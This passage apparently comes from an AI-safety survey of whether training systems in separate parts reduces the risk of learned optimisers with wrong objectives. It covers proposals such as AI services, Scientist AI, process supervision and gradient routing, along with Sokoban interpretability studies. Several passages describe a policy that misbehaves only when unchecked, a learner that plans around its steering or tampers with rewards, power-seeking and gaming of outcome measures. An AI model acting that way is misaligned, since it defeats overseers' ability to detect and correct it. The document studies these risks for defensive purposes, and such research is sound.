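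Belrose and Pope also argue that a network trained as a whole for a task generally does better than one assembled from separately trained, reusable modules. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who explains that a network whose goal is cleanly separable from the machinery that pursues it must keep information irrelevant to its current goal and forgo shortcuts that work only for that goal. They use this to argue that gradient descent is unlikely to produce a separate "goal slot" by itself. If they are right, developers who want a goal they can find and replace will have to impose the separation, and may have to accept a weaker model as a result.

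## The case that training in parts reduces the risk

People have proposed training in parts for different reasons, and only some of them had mesa-optimisers in mind. Several proposals are meant to make learned search less useful, so that it improves the training score less. Others are meant to control the objective of the search, on the assumption that a capable system will search. The proposals also divide the system in different places: between tasks, between prediction and planning, between successive steps of a job, or between regions of a single network. Evidence that one kind of division works is therefore only weak evidence that another does.

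### Many narrow services

An AI system that can do almost anything doesn't have to be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes an alternative he calls comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each perform some task. Together they cover everything a general agent could do, including developing new services. His standard example is translation, where a text goes in, another comes out, and the task is over. Deep knowledge of psychology, history or engineering might improve the translations, but Drexler sees no reason why it should lead to strategic behaviour.

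Drexler argues that stronger optimisation can make a system safer when its task is limited, although many writers on AI risk assume the opposite. A competitive race car can't carry passengers, and an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle. Abilities that a task doesn't need use computation, so training that penalises computation tends to exclude them. This only works if the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and penalises resource use and side effects. Developers can shape the system by setting the penalty for computation well above its market price. Planning uses computation too, so an optimised service should have little to spare for elaborate plans that don't help with its task. If a search process still formed, though, the same pressure would push it towards a proxy that needs little computation, as any speed penalty would.

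Hubinger and colleagues suggest AI services as a way to restrict tasks, because varied tasks make learned search worthwhile in their toy model. In the earlier illustrative example, with 10,000 bits of training and a cost of x² bits for x bits of search, one system with 200 tasks does best with 100 bits of search and no tuning. If twenty services split the tasks, each with ten tasks and 500 bits of training, the best amount of search falls to 5 bits per service. If search also has the fixed starting cost of 1,600 bits from the earlier variation, the services contain no search, because that exceeds the 500 bits each one has.

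Dividing the training lowers performance on each task. Without the starting cost, each service reaches only 52.5 bits per task, compared with 100 for the single system. Each service would need 975 bits of training to catch up, which would nearly double the total to 19,500. Real services could share components and overlap in what they learn, so they might need much less extra training. Hubinger and colleagues think a collection of services might remain competitive with a general system.

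A narrowly described task can also be varied enough to favour search. Chess is a single game, but its positions differ so much that search helps. Translation has the same problem, since the texts can be about anything, but it doesn't have a long horizon. Deceptive alignment requires a mesa-objective that concerns what happens after training has changed the model, and it is hard to see how a task that ends with each text would produce one. Drexler's proposal therefore seems to protect more against long-range objectives than against search itself.

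The boundaries between services give developers other means of control. A component can't output information that was missing from its inputs in both training and use, unless it can infer it. Drexler's example is that nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics without language. This limit holds however opaque the component is and whatever code it uses to communicate. Developers can also monitor which services a system calls. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, so a request for help synthesising neurotoxins could set off a warning.

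Separate components are easier to test as well. For example, if a model that predicts which actions people would approve of is a separate component, developers can check its predictions against people's actual judgements. An agent with its own goals might do well on the same test because it has an incentive to deceive the testers. Drexler would like to use such models of human approval to constrain other services. But Hubinger and colleagues think that predicting people may itself require machinery for optimisation, so training such a model might produce a mesa-optimiser.

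Drexler doesn't claim that these controls are sufficient. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he warns that interconnected services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He recommends studying the conditions under which this would happen.

### Writing the search by hand

If a system needs search, developers can build it in, which the 2019 mesa-optimisation paper calls hard-coded optimisation. A chess program that already has a powerful tree search gains less from learning another, so training is less likely to produce one. Drexler argues more generally that, given enough pressure for efficiency, a system trained with access to a good outside resource won't develop an equivalent of its own. Its developers can then see when it uses that ability, because it has to call on the resource.

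Hard-coding the search also gives developers more influence over the objective. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the base objective and attaching that model to a hand-written planner that searches for actions with a high predicted reward. The predictor effectively supplies the mesa-objective, so developers can score that objective directly during training.

Training for accurate prediction can use information that training on behaviour leaves unused. In the lamp example from the previous section, the reward arrived with the light, not with the button press. Suppose a model has to predict the reward at every second. If it expects the reward at the press, it predicts 1 when the reward is 0 and then 0 when the reward is 1, so its total squared error is 2 per press. A model that expects the reward when the lamp lights has an error of 0.

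Hubinger and colleagues emphasise that this kind of training selects for good predictions even where a bad prediction would produce a better policy. Suppose the planner searches only three moves ahead and the door is at the end of a long corridor. A predictor that wrongly predicted some reward for entering the corridor would help the agent reach the door. Gradient descent would strengthen that error if developers trained the whole system to reach doors, but would reduce it if they trained the predictor on accuracy alone, because the error raises the predictor's loss. The agent may then reach fewer doors until someone improves the planner.

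Dividing a model into separate networks isn't enough if they are all trained together. MuZero, a system that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without hard-coded rules, has one network that turns observations into internal states, another that predicts the next state, and a third that estimates the value of a state and suggests actions. The second network looks like a model of the world. But *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that works on AI for reasoning, points out that MuZero's developers trained all three together to maximise reward and stay consistent with one another. The networks only need to be useful when chained together, so the "world model" need not describe the world in a way that makes sense by itself.

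Even a separately trained predictor can learn the wrong objective. In mazes where every door is red, "reward for reaching a door" and "reward for reaching something red" predict every training reward perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the training data still don't determine what the predictor will do in new situations, so the method can't guarantee robust alignment. A planner makes this problem worse because it searches for whatever the predictor rates highest, including things rated highly by mistake.

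### Leaving out the planner

In response to that danger, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals in the world (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025). One part, the world model, generates theories that could account for the data, and the other, an inference machine, uses those theories to answer questions. Both work with explicit probabilities, so the system can spread its confidence over several explanations when the data don't settle which is right. In the red-door example, it would keep both hypotheses open instead of committing to one.

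People could consult such a system for research, or use it to check the actions of a separate AI agent. The system would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

Leaving out the planner doesn't rule out a hidden one, because training could in principle produce a network that slants its answers to bring about some outcome. The main defence in Bengio and colleagues' proposal is the training target. Given the data and a starting set of assumptions, each question has one correct probability, and a perfectly trained network would have to output it. That leaves no freedom to choose answers that serve another purpose. This is a better safeguard than training a network to give answers that people like, since many different answers could please them. But real networks only approximate the correct probabilities,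 and the argument doesn't show that their errors will be random rather than slanted towards some objective.

### A learner and the system that steers it

A system can also be divided into a part that learns and plans and a part that steers it, as Byrnes (2020) describes in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*. Programmers write the first part, the inner layer, as an algorithm that builds a model of the world, makes plans and acts. It keeps learning as it runs, without being reset. The second part, the base layer, monitors the inner layer in real time and sends signals that steer it towards some goals and away from others. In the simplest case, the signal is a reward, and the inner layer learns which things in its model of the world go with reward and makes plans to get them.

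Byrnes thinks that, roughly, the human neocortex (the brain's outer layer) learns and plans, while older parts of the brain steer it. For example, someone who finds a new food delicious acquires a new goal, and may go to a different shop to buy it again.

Unlike in mesa-optimisation, programmers here install the optimiser deliberately, so they know how it learns but not what goals it will come to pursue. The system starts in a simple, known state and becomes harder to understand as its model of the world grows.

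Byrnes presents the design partly as a forecast, because he thinks advanced AI is at least as likely to take this form as to come from a search over algorithms. One reason is that if a system needs years of experience to build a model of the world, a search over algorithms has to run each candidate for years before scoring it. Byrnes compares this with training a network at one gradient step per decade. A steered learner might need only one very long run, or perhaps a few dozen while its developers fix problems.

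The safety advantage is that developers can build in ways to steer the learner. Besides sending rewards, they might use interpretability tools to find a goal in the learner and edit it, or install a channel that lets spoken commands set its goals. They can't write a goal such as making paperclips into the code at the start, because the learner has no concept of a paperclip until it has learned one.

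Steering leaves its own inner alignment problem, because the learner's goals can differ from the formula that the base layer uses to calculate rewards. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses to try a drug for fear of addiction. The person foresees that the drug would give them a new goal, and avoids it because of the goals they already have. An advanced learner could avoid correction in the same way. One commenter suggested that a misaligned learner might try to escape its steering early and clumsily, which would warn its developers. Byrnes replied that he wouldn't rely on this, because by the time the learner could represent how the steering worked, it might also be able to plan around it skilfully.

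Making the learner value the steering signal itself wouldn't solve the problem either. Byrnes compares such a learner to a hedonist and expects it to be motivated to tamper with the source of its rewards. He would prefer to steer it towards something like the programmers' intentions.

He also disagrees with separating the prediction of reward from the choice of actions. A system needs a good model of the world to infer that the rewards are for paperclips, and much the same model to work out how to make them. Byrnes therefore favours a single model for both jobs, at least in a powerful agent. If he is right, the hand-written planner with a separate predictor would either duplicate much of the learning or need its two parts to share a world model. Sharing one needn't undo the separation of objectives, but developers would have to ensure that training one part didn't distort what the other relied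 on.

### Supervising the steps

Developers can divide the work a system does and judge each piece, instead of dividing the system by function. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought argue for this in "Supervise Process, not Outcomes" (2022). Developers train an outcome-based system end to end on its final results. In a process-based system, people break the task into steps they can understand and supervise the reasoning at each one.

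They compare this to how people come to trust complicated projects. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and used well-understood modules, even though they hadn't watched a series of similar telescopes succeed.

In machine learning, for example, developers could build a question-answering system by training one network to turn questions into search queries, another to pick relevant extracts from the results, and a third to write a summary. Each network would learn separately, from human demonstrations or from feedback on its own step. WebGPT, an existing system, was a compromise, because it divided the work in the same way but learned its search strategies from ratings of its final answers.

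Ought mainly wants to address misalignment caused by systems gaming outcome measures. Developers can't specify everything they care about, so they reward proxies that don't distinguish good results from results that only look good. As systems become more capable, corrupting the measurement may become easier than doing the work. If nobody trains the system on the outcome, training doesn't reinforce that corruption.

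This is mostly an argument about outer alignment, but Ought adds one about inner alignment. Ought thinks inner failures are most likely in models that can build up extensive hidden knowledge, comparable to whole branches of science that people can't follow. Small components with limited computation and little memory that people can't read can build up less of it. On this view, separation helps because each part is small, so the protection weakens as the parts grow.

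Byrnes examined a different version of the idea in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), after a long exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky's version doesn't limit hidden computation. For example, an AI system could think for five hours, without access to the internet or people, and then propose sending an email. A human auditor would judge whether sending it seemed like a good idea, without waiting to see what happened. Training would use that judgement to adjust only the computation that led to that proposal.

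The essential rule is that no learning signal passes back through real events. Byrnes compares this to a stop-gradient between one step and the next. Suppose a proposed action gives the system more money or influence, and this makes the rest of the project go better. Ordinary reinforcement learning could strengthen whatever led to the action, and over many rounds the system might become skilled at seeking power. If training doesn't use the consequences, it can't strengthen the behaviour in this way. The idea is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and a later section covers experiments with it.

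Byrnes accepts that this would solve the problem of gradually reinforced power-seeking, although the system could still learn to write proposals that look better than they are. He doesn't think it would solve goal misgeneralisation. Auditors care about what happens next, so a system can better predict what they will approve of if it has expectations about the future. It might then acquire preferences about the future that help it pass each audit. Training would favour such preferences, and their difference from the intended goal might show up only when an opportunity arose that no audit had covered.

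Byrnes says that if each step under process supervision contained only a little hidden computation, he would stop worrying about a sudden betrayal but would doubt that the system could do much useful work. Ought is more optimistic that hard intellectual tasks can be divided into small steps. This may depend on the task, and the answer may be different for reviewing medical studies than for inventing a new kind of sensor.

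Ought also recognises that developers will feel pressure to undo the separation. They can improve the overall performance of a system of meaningful parts by training all the parts together, but the parts then gradually lose their separate meanings. Computer vision and language processing both moved from structured systems to end-to-end training because it worked much better. Even Drexler's services only partly satisfy Ought's principle, because each has a clear role in the larger system but may still learn from outcomes within that role.

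### Choosing where the learning goes

The remaining proposal accepts that training may produce something unwanted and tries to control where in the network it forms. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) apply data-dependent masks to gradients during the backward pass, leaving the forward pass unchanged. For instance, developers could let training examples of a dangerous skill update only a chosen group of neurons. After training, they can delete (ablate) the group in the hope of removing the skill with it.

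Gradient routing requires much less understanding of the network than finding a capability after ordinary training. Cloud and colleagues argue that developers don't have to explain everything a network does, and that controlling a few properties that matter for safety, such as hazardous knowledge or the capacity for deception, might be enough. The method also responds to the previous section's point that gradient descent is unlikely to put a goal in a separate, replaceable part by itself, because developers choose the part in advance.

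Routing also influences the inside of a model without changing its loss, which matters because a penalty can reward concealment. Suppose that an unwanted behaviour earns 1 point each time it occurs. Overseers check 1 per cent of cases and deduct 200 points whenever they find it. The average scores for three policies are then:

| Policy | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Always shows the behaviour | −1 | 1 |
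| Shows it only when nobody checks | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Never shows it | 0 | 0 |

When overseers penalise the misbehaviour they catch, good behaviour scores higher than open misbehaviour, but a policy that can detect when someone is checking scores highest by misbehaving only when no one is. Without the penalty, the policy gains nothing by hiding its misbehaviour. Overseers who use gradient routing can leave the score unchanged and use the cases they check to direct the misbehaviour into one part of the model, which they later remove.

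For this to work, the chosen part must also take up what the network learns from the other 99 per cent of cases. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption, and report signs of it in small experiments that a later section examines. If absorption fails, the behaviour will also form outside the chosen part, and ablating that part will not remove it there. The argument also holds only if developers can label at least some examples of what they want to remove. Labelling is easier for text about a dangerous subject than for a mesa-objective, which may have produced only good behaviour so far.

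| Proposal | What it separates | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI services (Drexler; Hubinger and colleagues) | Tasks, with limits on time, resources and information | Learned search that varied tasks would favour, and objectives that extend beyond the task |
| Hand-written planner with a trained predictor (Hubinger and colleagues) | Predicting the objective from choosing actions | Learned search, and wrong objectives that survive because they lead to good actions |
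| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | A world model from the part that answers questions, with no planner | Pursuit of goals by a system that people use for explanation and prediction |
| Steered optimiser (Byrnes) | The part that learns and plans from the part that sends rewards | Dependence on an unknown learning algorithm, and goals that developers can't correct as they form |
| Process supervision (Ought) | Steps of a task, each with its own demonstrations or feedback | Gaming of final results, and extensive hidden knowledge in one large model |
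| Audits of single steps (Karnofsky's version) | The learning signal from the real consequences of actions | Gradual reinforcement of power-seeking |
| Gradient routing (Cloud and colleagues) | The regions of a network that different data can update | Unwanted capabilities spreading through the network, and penalties that reward concealment |

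## The case that training in parts leaves the risk in place

Most proposals for training in parts control how each part learns. The objections mostly concern what the parts do once someone connects them, and whether developers would accept the drawbacks of keeping them apart. Several objections show only that a wrong objective could survive the separation, not that it usually would.

### A search that spans several parts

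Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser allows the search to be spread across several parts of a system. For example, developers could train three models, each on its own data, and then connect them. One model proposes plans, another predicts what each plan would lead to, and the third scores the predictions. The combined system searches for plans that score well on an objective, even though none of the three models searches on its own and no gradient ever passed between them.

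Developers can build a search like this without thinking of it as one. For example, a script might prompt a language model for a piece of work, send the result to a separately trained checker, and repeat until the checker accepts. This loop searches for work that the checker accepts. Say that on an easy task 10 per cent of drafts are good and pass, while 1 per cent are bad and pass by mistake. Then one in eleven accepted drafts is bad. If only 0.1 per cent of drafts are good and pass on a harder task, and 1 per cent are still bad and pass by mistake, ten in eleven accepted drafts are bad, even though neither model was trained to deceive anyone.

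Neither example is strictly mesa-optimisation, because people wrote the loop and training did not find it. Gradient descent can produce a search that spans two parts only if something fits the parts to each other. A shared gradient would do this, but it can be enough for one part to learn to use the other. For example, a planner trained while connected to a finished predictor can learn to send it candidate plans and act on its predictions. The resulting search uses both parts, even though the planner's loss never changes the predictor.

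If neither part learns from the other's outputs, and nobody selects among the assembled systems, a joint search could arise only by accident or from the way people connected the parts. Training without a shared gradient therefore doesn't rule out a joint search, but it removes one of the main ways one could form.

### A detector and a planner

This invented example adapts the red-door maze. Developers train a detector on labelled pictures in which every door is red and nothing else is. The detector learns to flag red things and scores perfectly. Separately, they train a planner in mazes where they flag the target themselves. The planner learns to reach whatever is flagged and also scores perfectly. No gradient passes between the two. The developers then connect the two and run them in a maze with blue doors and red boxes.

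| Object | Correct label | Detector's output | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red door (training) | Door | Flag | Goes to it |
| Blue door | Door | No flag | Ignores it |
| Red box | Not a door | Flag | Goes to it |

Together, the planner and detector go to the red boxes as skilfully as an agent trained in one piece might. The detector flags red things, and the planner searches for a way to reach whatever is flagged. The detector has no objective of its own, and the planner has the objective its developers intended, so only the combined system has the wrong objective. Separate training couldn't prevent this, because the detector's data contained nothing to distinguish doors from red things.

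Defenders of separation can fairly reply that the error now sits in the detector. Developers can test the detector on photographs of blue doors and red boxes without running a maze. They can add those pictures to its training data and put the corrected detector back without retraining the planner. In an agent trained as one network, the same mistake might be spread across weights that also handle navigation, and developers might notice it only when the agent walked to a box.

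This reply works because the connection between the parts is narrow and its meaning is known. The detector sends one yes-or-no flag per object, so with ten objects in view there are 1,024 possible messages, and a person looking at the scene can tell which one is right. The planner was also trained on correct flags, so a better detector gives it inputs closer to its training data. Separation makes it easier to test a blue door, but someone still has to think of that test.

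This reply fails if the connection is wide and learned. Suppose the detector instead passes on 512 numbers from its internal computation, each stored in 8 bits, and the planner learns to use whatever in them correlates with reward. There are about 10¹²³³ possible messages, and nobody has assigned a meaning to any of them. The numbers may contain a reliable signal for "door" and another for "red". If the planner uses the signal for "red", the detector can pass every test of door recognition while the pair still goes to the boxes. Retraining the detector may also break the planner, as in the model with two weights, because it changes the numbers the planner has adapted to.

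### What a mask leaves unchanged

Gradient routing separates regions of a single network, where the connections are usually wide. In the sample code that Cloud and colleagues give, a masked layer passes on

$$x = m\,a + (1 - m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

where a is the value the layer computed, m is the mask, and "stop" is a stop-gradient. If a is 5 and m is 0.3, then x is 1.5 + 3.5 = 5, and it would be 5 for any other m. The mask affects only the gradient, which here falls to 30 per cent of its usual size. A region that never learns from certain data therefore still processes those data, and later layers can use the result.

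Gradient routing depends on this open connection. Cloud and colleagues explain absorption this way: in the forward pass, the chosen region helps to predict related unlabelled data, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to reduce by learning the same thing. *Selective modularity*, a 2025 research agenda for gradient routing, considers closing the connection too. If developers switched off a "harmful" region while the network trained on harmful text, that region couldn't reduce the error, and the rest of the network would learn to predict the text instead.

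Developers can close the connection after training by deleting the region. That answers the objection only for capabilities they can do without, and a detector and a planner both have to keep working. A mask limits which parameters the data can update, but the updated region can still use planning machinery that formed elsewhere in the network. Deleting the region might therefore remove a wrong objective but leave in place a search that could serve another. Developers would often want to keep that machinery, because useful tasks need planning too. Cloud and colleagues call capabilities that overlap in this way entangled. They accept that removing one may unavoidably harm another, and claim only that routing could plausibly improve the trade-off.

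A very capable model might also work out deleted knowledge again from the information it is given. *Selective modularity* accepts that this may happen but argues that a model that has to do so will be less effective at causing harm and easier to monitor. This argument is more convincing for a long technical procedure than for an objective, which may take only a few words to state.

### Parts large enough to search

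Dividing a system into parts doesn't help much if one of them is a mesa-optimiser. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo raises this as a dilemma for the collection of services described in Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

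Some work is hard to divide. Ngo gives the example of his own critique, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. The impression came from conversations, reading and background knowledge, and it changed as he wrote. He doesn't see how several services could share the understanding of such ideas, or how one service that understood them would work with another that wrote the critique. If a single service did both, its task would be large and varied, which favours learned search.

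Even when work divides well, something has to choose which services to use and in what order. Ngo calls this an overseer service. He accepts that developers can train many services to be concerned only with the current task, but an overseer might have to carry out and monitor plans of any length. Search seems suited to this role, since a task that takes five calls, with 20 services to choose from, has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences of calls. Splitting work among narrow services may therefore reduce the variety each one handles but concentrate that variety in the overseer.

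Ngo guesses that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of limited services too. If so, they disagree about whether such an overseer could compete. An overseer's plans may run for a long time, which is a greater concern than its need for broad knowledge. Broad knowledge doesn't make an overseer dangerous by itself, since a translation system needs it too.

Limiting a part to prediction might not keep search out of it either. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that an intelligent "tool" AI, one that only provides information for people to act on, would have search processes and planners inside it. Gwern thought this mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text, turned out to be good at playing the role of an agent. That may point to internal search, but learned heuristics can also produce behaviour that looks purposeful.

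The objection is weaker for the small components that Ought prefers, but the other half of Ngo's dilemma is that such components may not be able to do hard work.

### Selecting the whole system by its results

A stop-gradient blocks one way for a whole system's results to shape its parts, but others remain. The most direct is to train the assembled system on a reward, letting gradients cross the boundary again. Developers might also leave the gradients blocked but tune settings, such as the size of each part, to improve the overall score. Gwern argues that these settings do not differ from one another in principle, and that learning algorithms could take over choosing them all. Developers also select on overall performance when they compare finished versions and release the one that works best.

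Choosing between versions of an AI system by their real-world results can undo the effect of auditing single steps, where training ignores the real consequences of the system's proposals. Suppose developers train sixteen versions with such audits, try each on real projects, and keep the one whose projects go best. That version may have done well because its proposals tended to gain it money or influence, in which case the developers have selected for consequences that the audits never rewarded.

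The strength of this effect can be roughly measured in bits of optimisation. Choosing one version out of sixteen contributes at most four bits. Ten such rounds, each starting from the previous winner, contribute at most forty, compared with the 10,000 bits of training in the earlier illustration. On those figures, choosing among versions could do little to build a planner from nothing. But one bit is enough to choose between two existing detectors, one that responds to doors and one that responds to red.

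Safety tests can add to the problem. If ten of 100 versions have a fault that the tests detect, and two have a fault that the tests miss, discarding the ten reduces the share of faulty versions from 12 per cent to about 2 per cent. But if the fault raises a version's score, and the developers release the highest-scoring version that remains, they will release one of the two faulty ones.

Penalties cause the same problem during training when a model can avoid them by hiding its faults. *Selective modularity* suggests that when oversight is limited, developers may do better to use the faults they find to understand and modify a system's internal mechanisms, instead of penalising those faults.

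Developers can limit selection on the whole system by choosing detectors and planners each with their own tests, and using the overall result only as a final check. But few companies will ignore how well the whole product works when choosing its parts. The strength of this objection therefore depends on how many rounds of selection a system goes through, and on whether the measure of success rewards something its developers didn't intend.

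### Competition from undivided systems

Developers may abandon separate training, even if it works, because undivided systems may perform better. Gwern similarly argues that agents, which act by themselves, tend to outperform tools, which leave the acting to people, partly because agents are faster. If a person overseeing a trading algorithm accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the whole process. In general, a step that can't be shortened and takes up a fraction h of the original time limits the speedup to a factor of 1/h. The same limit would apply if people read the messages passing between two parts.

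Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to consult outside resources. For example, the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. In what Gwern calls a trivial proof, an agent can always decline to act, so it can do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

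This argument is about agency, and only part of it applies to separate training. A system can act by itself even if its parts were trained separately, and an image classifier trained end to end takes no actions. But the proof has a counterpart for divided networks. An undivided network could set the connections between its parts to zero, so the best undivided network must score at least as well as the best divided one of the same size. This result compares only the best possible networks on a given score, and doesn't show which network gradient descent will find or what either would do in a maze with blue doors.

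Ngo's version bears more directly on training in parts. He thinks requiring people to specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it communicates would be very uncompetitive, though he doesn't object to modular systems in general. Like Ought, he points to the success of end-to-end training. Without that requirement, he adds, each lobe of the human brain could count as a "service", and the combination would be unsafe in all the standard ways. The defenders' reply about the detector depends on a narrow connection with a known meaning, which Ngo expects competition to eliminate.

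Undivided systems can also save effort by sharing what they learn. In a made-up example, ten tasks each need 100 units of a common skill, such as understanding language, and 10 units of their own. Ten separate models have to learn 1,100 units in total, while one shared model has to learn 200. Critics of gradient routing raise the same objection, and Cloud and colleagues report that their method made a small language model worse at the material they wanted it to keep, in proportion to how much data they routed. Developers could share the common skill and separate only the rest, but the shared part would then learn from every task, making it a likely place for a general search to form.

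Ngo also expects competition to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's advice, a company has little reason to keep a human in the job. Narrow systems might then merge into a single system that makes decisions and acts on a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". In Drexler's report, concrete human goals guide the development of new services, and Ngo says Drexler agrees that giving a system an unbounded goal would be dangerous.

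Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to build them to continue. The competition argument is about which systems people will build, so it isn't evidence that divided systems are unsafe. Ngo himself thinks that a superintelligent collection of services would be significantly less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent, and that systems built from limited modules deserve more research. If he is right, the value of training in parts depends on making it cheaper, or on rules that apply to every competitor.

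### The disputed facts

The two sides don't always contradict each other. Most defenders claim that separation makes a wrong objective less likely or easier to correct, and showing that one could still form doesn't refute that. They disagree about how much protection remains once the parts are working together, which depends on several factual questions:

- Do trained networks contain searches, and does a search sit in one region or extend across many? Boundaries between regions are most useful if it sits in one.
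- How large and varied does a task have to be before gradient descent builds a search for it? Small parts offer protection only if they can do useful work below that point.
- Can people divide hard work into parts that exchange messages they understand? Drexler and Ought are more optimistic about this than Ngo.
- When developers route labelled examples to one region, does related learning also go there, or does it form elsewhere too?
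- When one part learns from another's outputs, how much does it come to depend on information that nobody meant to send?
- How much does repeated selection among assembled systems change their parts, given how few bits each choice contributes?
- How much performance does separation cost, and does the cost grow or shrink as models get larger?

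## Do trained networks contain learned optimisers, and where do they sit?

The danger that Hubinger and colleagues described requires three things to be true of the same system. It must search, meaning that it compares options at run time and picks one. It must have a stable objective, which stays the same from one situation to the next. That objective must also differ from the training signal. These conditions can occur separately. A chess program can search with exactly the objective its developers wrote, and an agent can reliably head for the wrong place out of habit, without comparing anything. Researchers have looked inside a few trained networks for search, and people often conflate the three conditions when they cite the results as evidence for mesa-optimisers in general.

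Where a search sits in the network also matters, because a boundary between parts can confine the search only if all of it is on one side.

### A puzzle player that plans its routes

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The most studied network, called a DRC, has three layers that run three times before each move, and it carries its internal state from one move to the next. Its designers gave it no planner and no model of the game.

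Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in this network using linear probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square, one set of probes predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and another predicted from which side the agent would next step onto it. Probes given the network's state did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions from the network's state traced routes from boxes to targets.

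A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues built simple levels where the agent normally takes a short route instead of a long one. They added the probes' patterns for the long route to the activity of one layer and counted how often the agent solved the level by that route. As a control, they added patterns from untrained probes.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: trained probes | Agent's route: control | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: control |
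|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on much harder, standard levels. They redirected a box in 49.3 per cent of attempts, or 82.5 per cent if they counted success with any alternative direction. Their probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy.

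When the agent has to stand still for a few steps at the start, its plans also become more accurate and it solves more levels. Sometimes the agent walks in a circle before touching a box, even though every step lowers its score by 0.1 points. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave it six free steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. A fixed table of responses would gain nothing from waiting, so the circles are further evidence that the network does useful computation at run time.

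### How the network builds a route

In a later study, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network's state contains 96 channels, each of which is a map of the board with one number per square. In 59 of these, which they call path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a certain direction. The network fills in the maps in four steps, which overlap in time:

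1. Some weights mark short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Others extend these pieces, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another can form.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

When the researchers cut the connections responsible for the last step, two equally good routes both stayed active. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing what the other 37 channels had stored reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

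Taufeeque's group reached different conclusions in its two Sokoban studies about whether this is search. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. The group concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this, because they couldn't find anything in it that represented a plan's value. In 2025 they wrote that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. They now thought that the numbers in the path channels act somewhat like values, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the stronger path wins.

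The network clearly forms competing routes and settles on one, which is good evidence for the first claim. The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a six-step route should score 0.4 more than a ten-step one. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't encode the length of a plan. The network tends to settle on shorter routes because they connect sooner. If every route grew by one square at each end per round of computation, the six-step route would connect after three rounds and the ten-step one after five, so the network would select the shorter route without scoring either.

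Taufeeque and colleagues treat this as a benign difference between the learned values and the reward, and they used it to make the agent take the longer of two paths. It supports the third claim only slightly, because the agent still pushes boxes onto targets, as its developers intended.

### A boundary across the planner

Bush and colleagues' probes worked about equally well in all three layers. The last layer feeds back into the first, so the network can start a route in one layer and finish it in another several moves later. A boundary between layers would therefore split the search between parts.

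A boundary around all three layers would contain the whole planner. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's final section, which turns the plan into a move, with simple readouts. The three layers could then solve some levels larger than any they had trained on, including 64 of the 484 with both sides longer than ten squares. But such a broad boundary wouldn't help developers delete a wrong objective while keeping the ability to plan.

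Developers could instead try to separate groups of channels that run through all the layers. The path channels form such a group, and most of the channels that mark the targets lie outside it. This is mildly encouraging for attempts to separate a goal from the computation that pursues it. However, the researchers found these groups by inspecting a trained network, and they couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels. Developers who assign regions before training wouldn't have this information. The DRC is also unusually easy to interpret because its internal maps have the same layout as the board.

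### Looking ahead in chess

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a strong chess network would plausibly have to learn to search. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, provides a partial test of this. It combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search, and the network learns to predict which moves the search will favour. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the tree search. On its own, the network chooses a move in a single forward pass through 15 layers.

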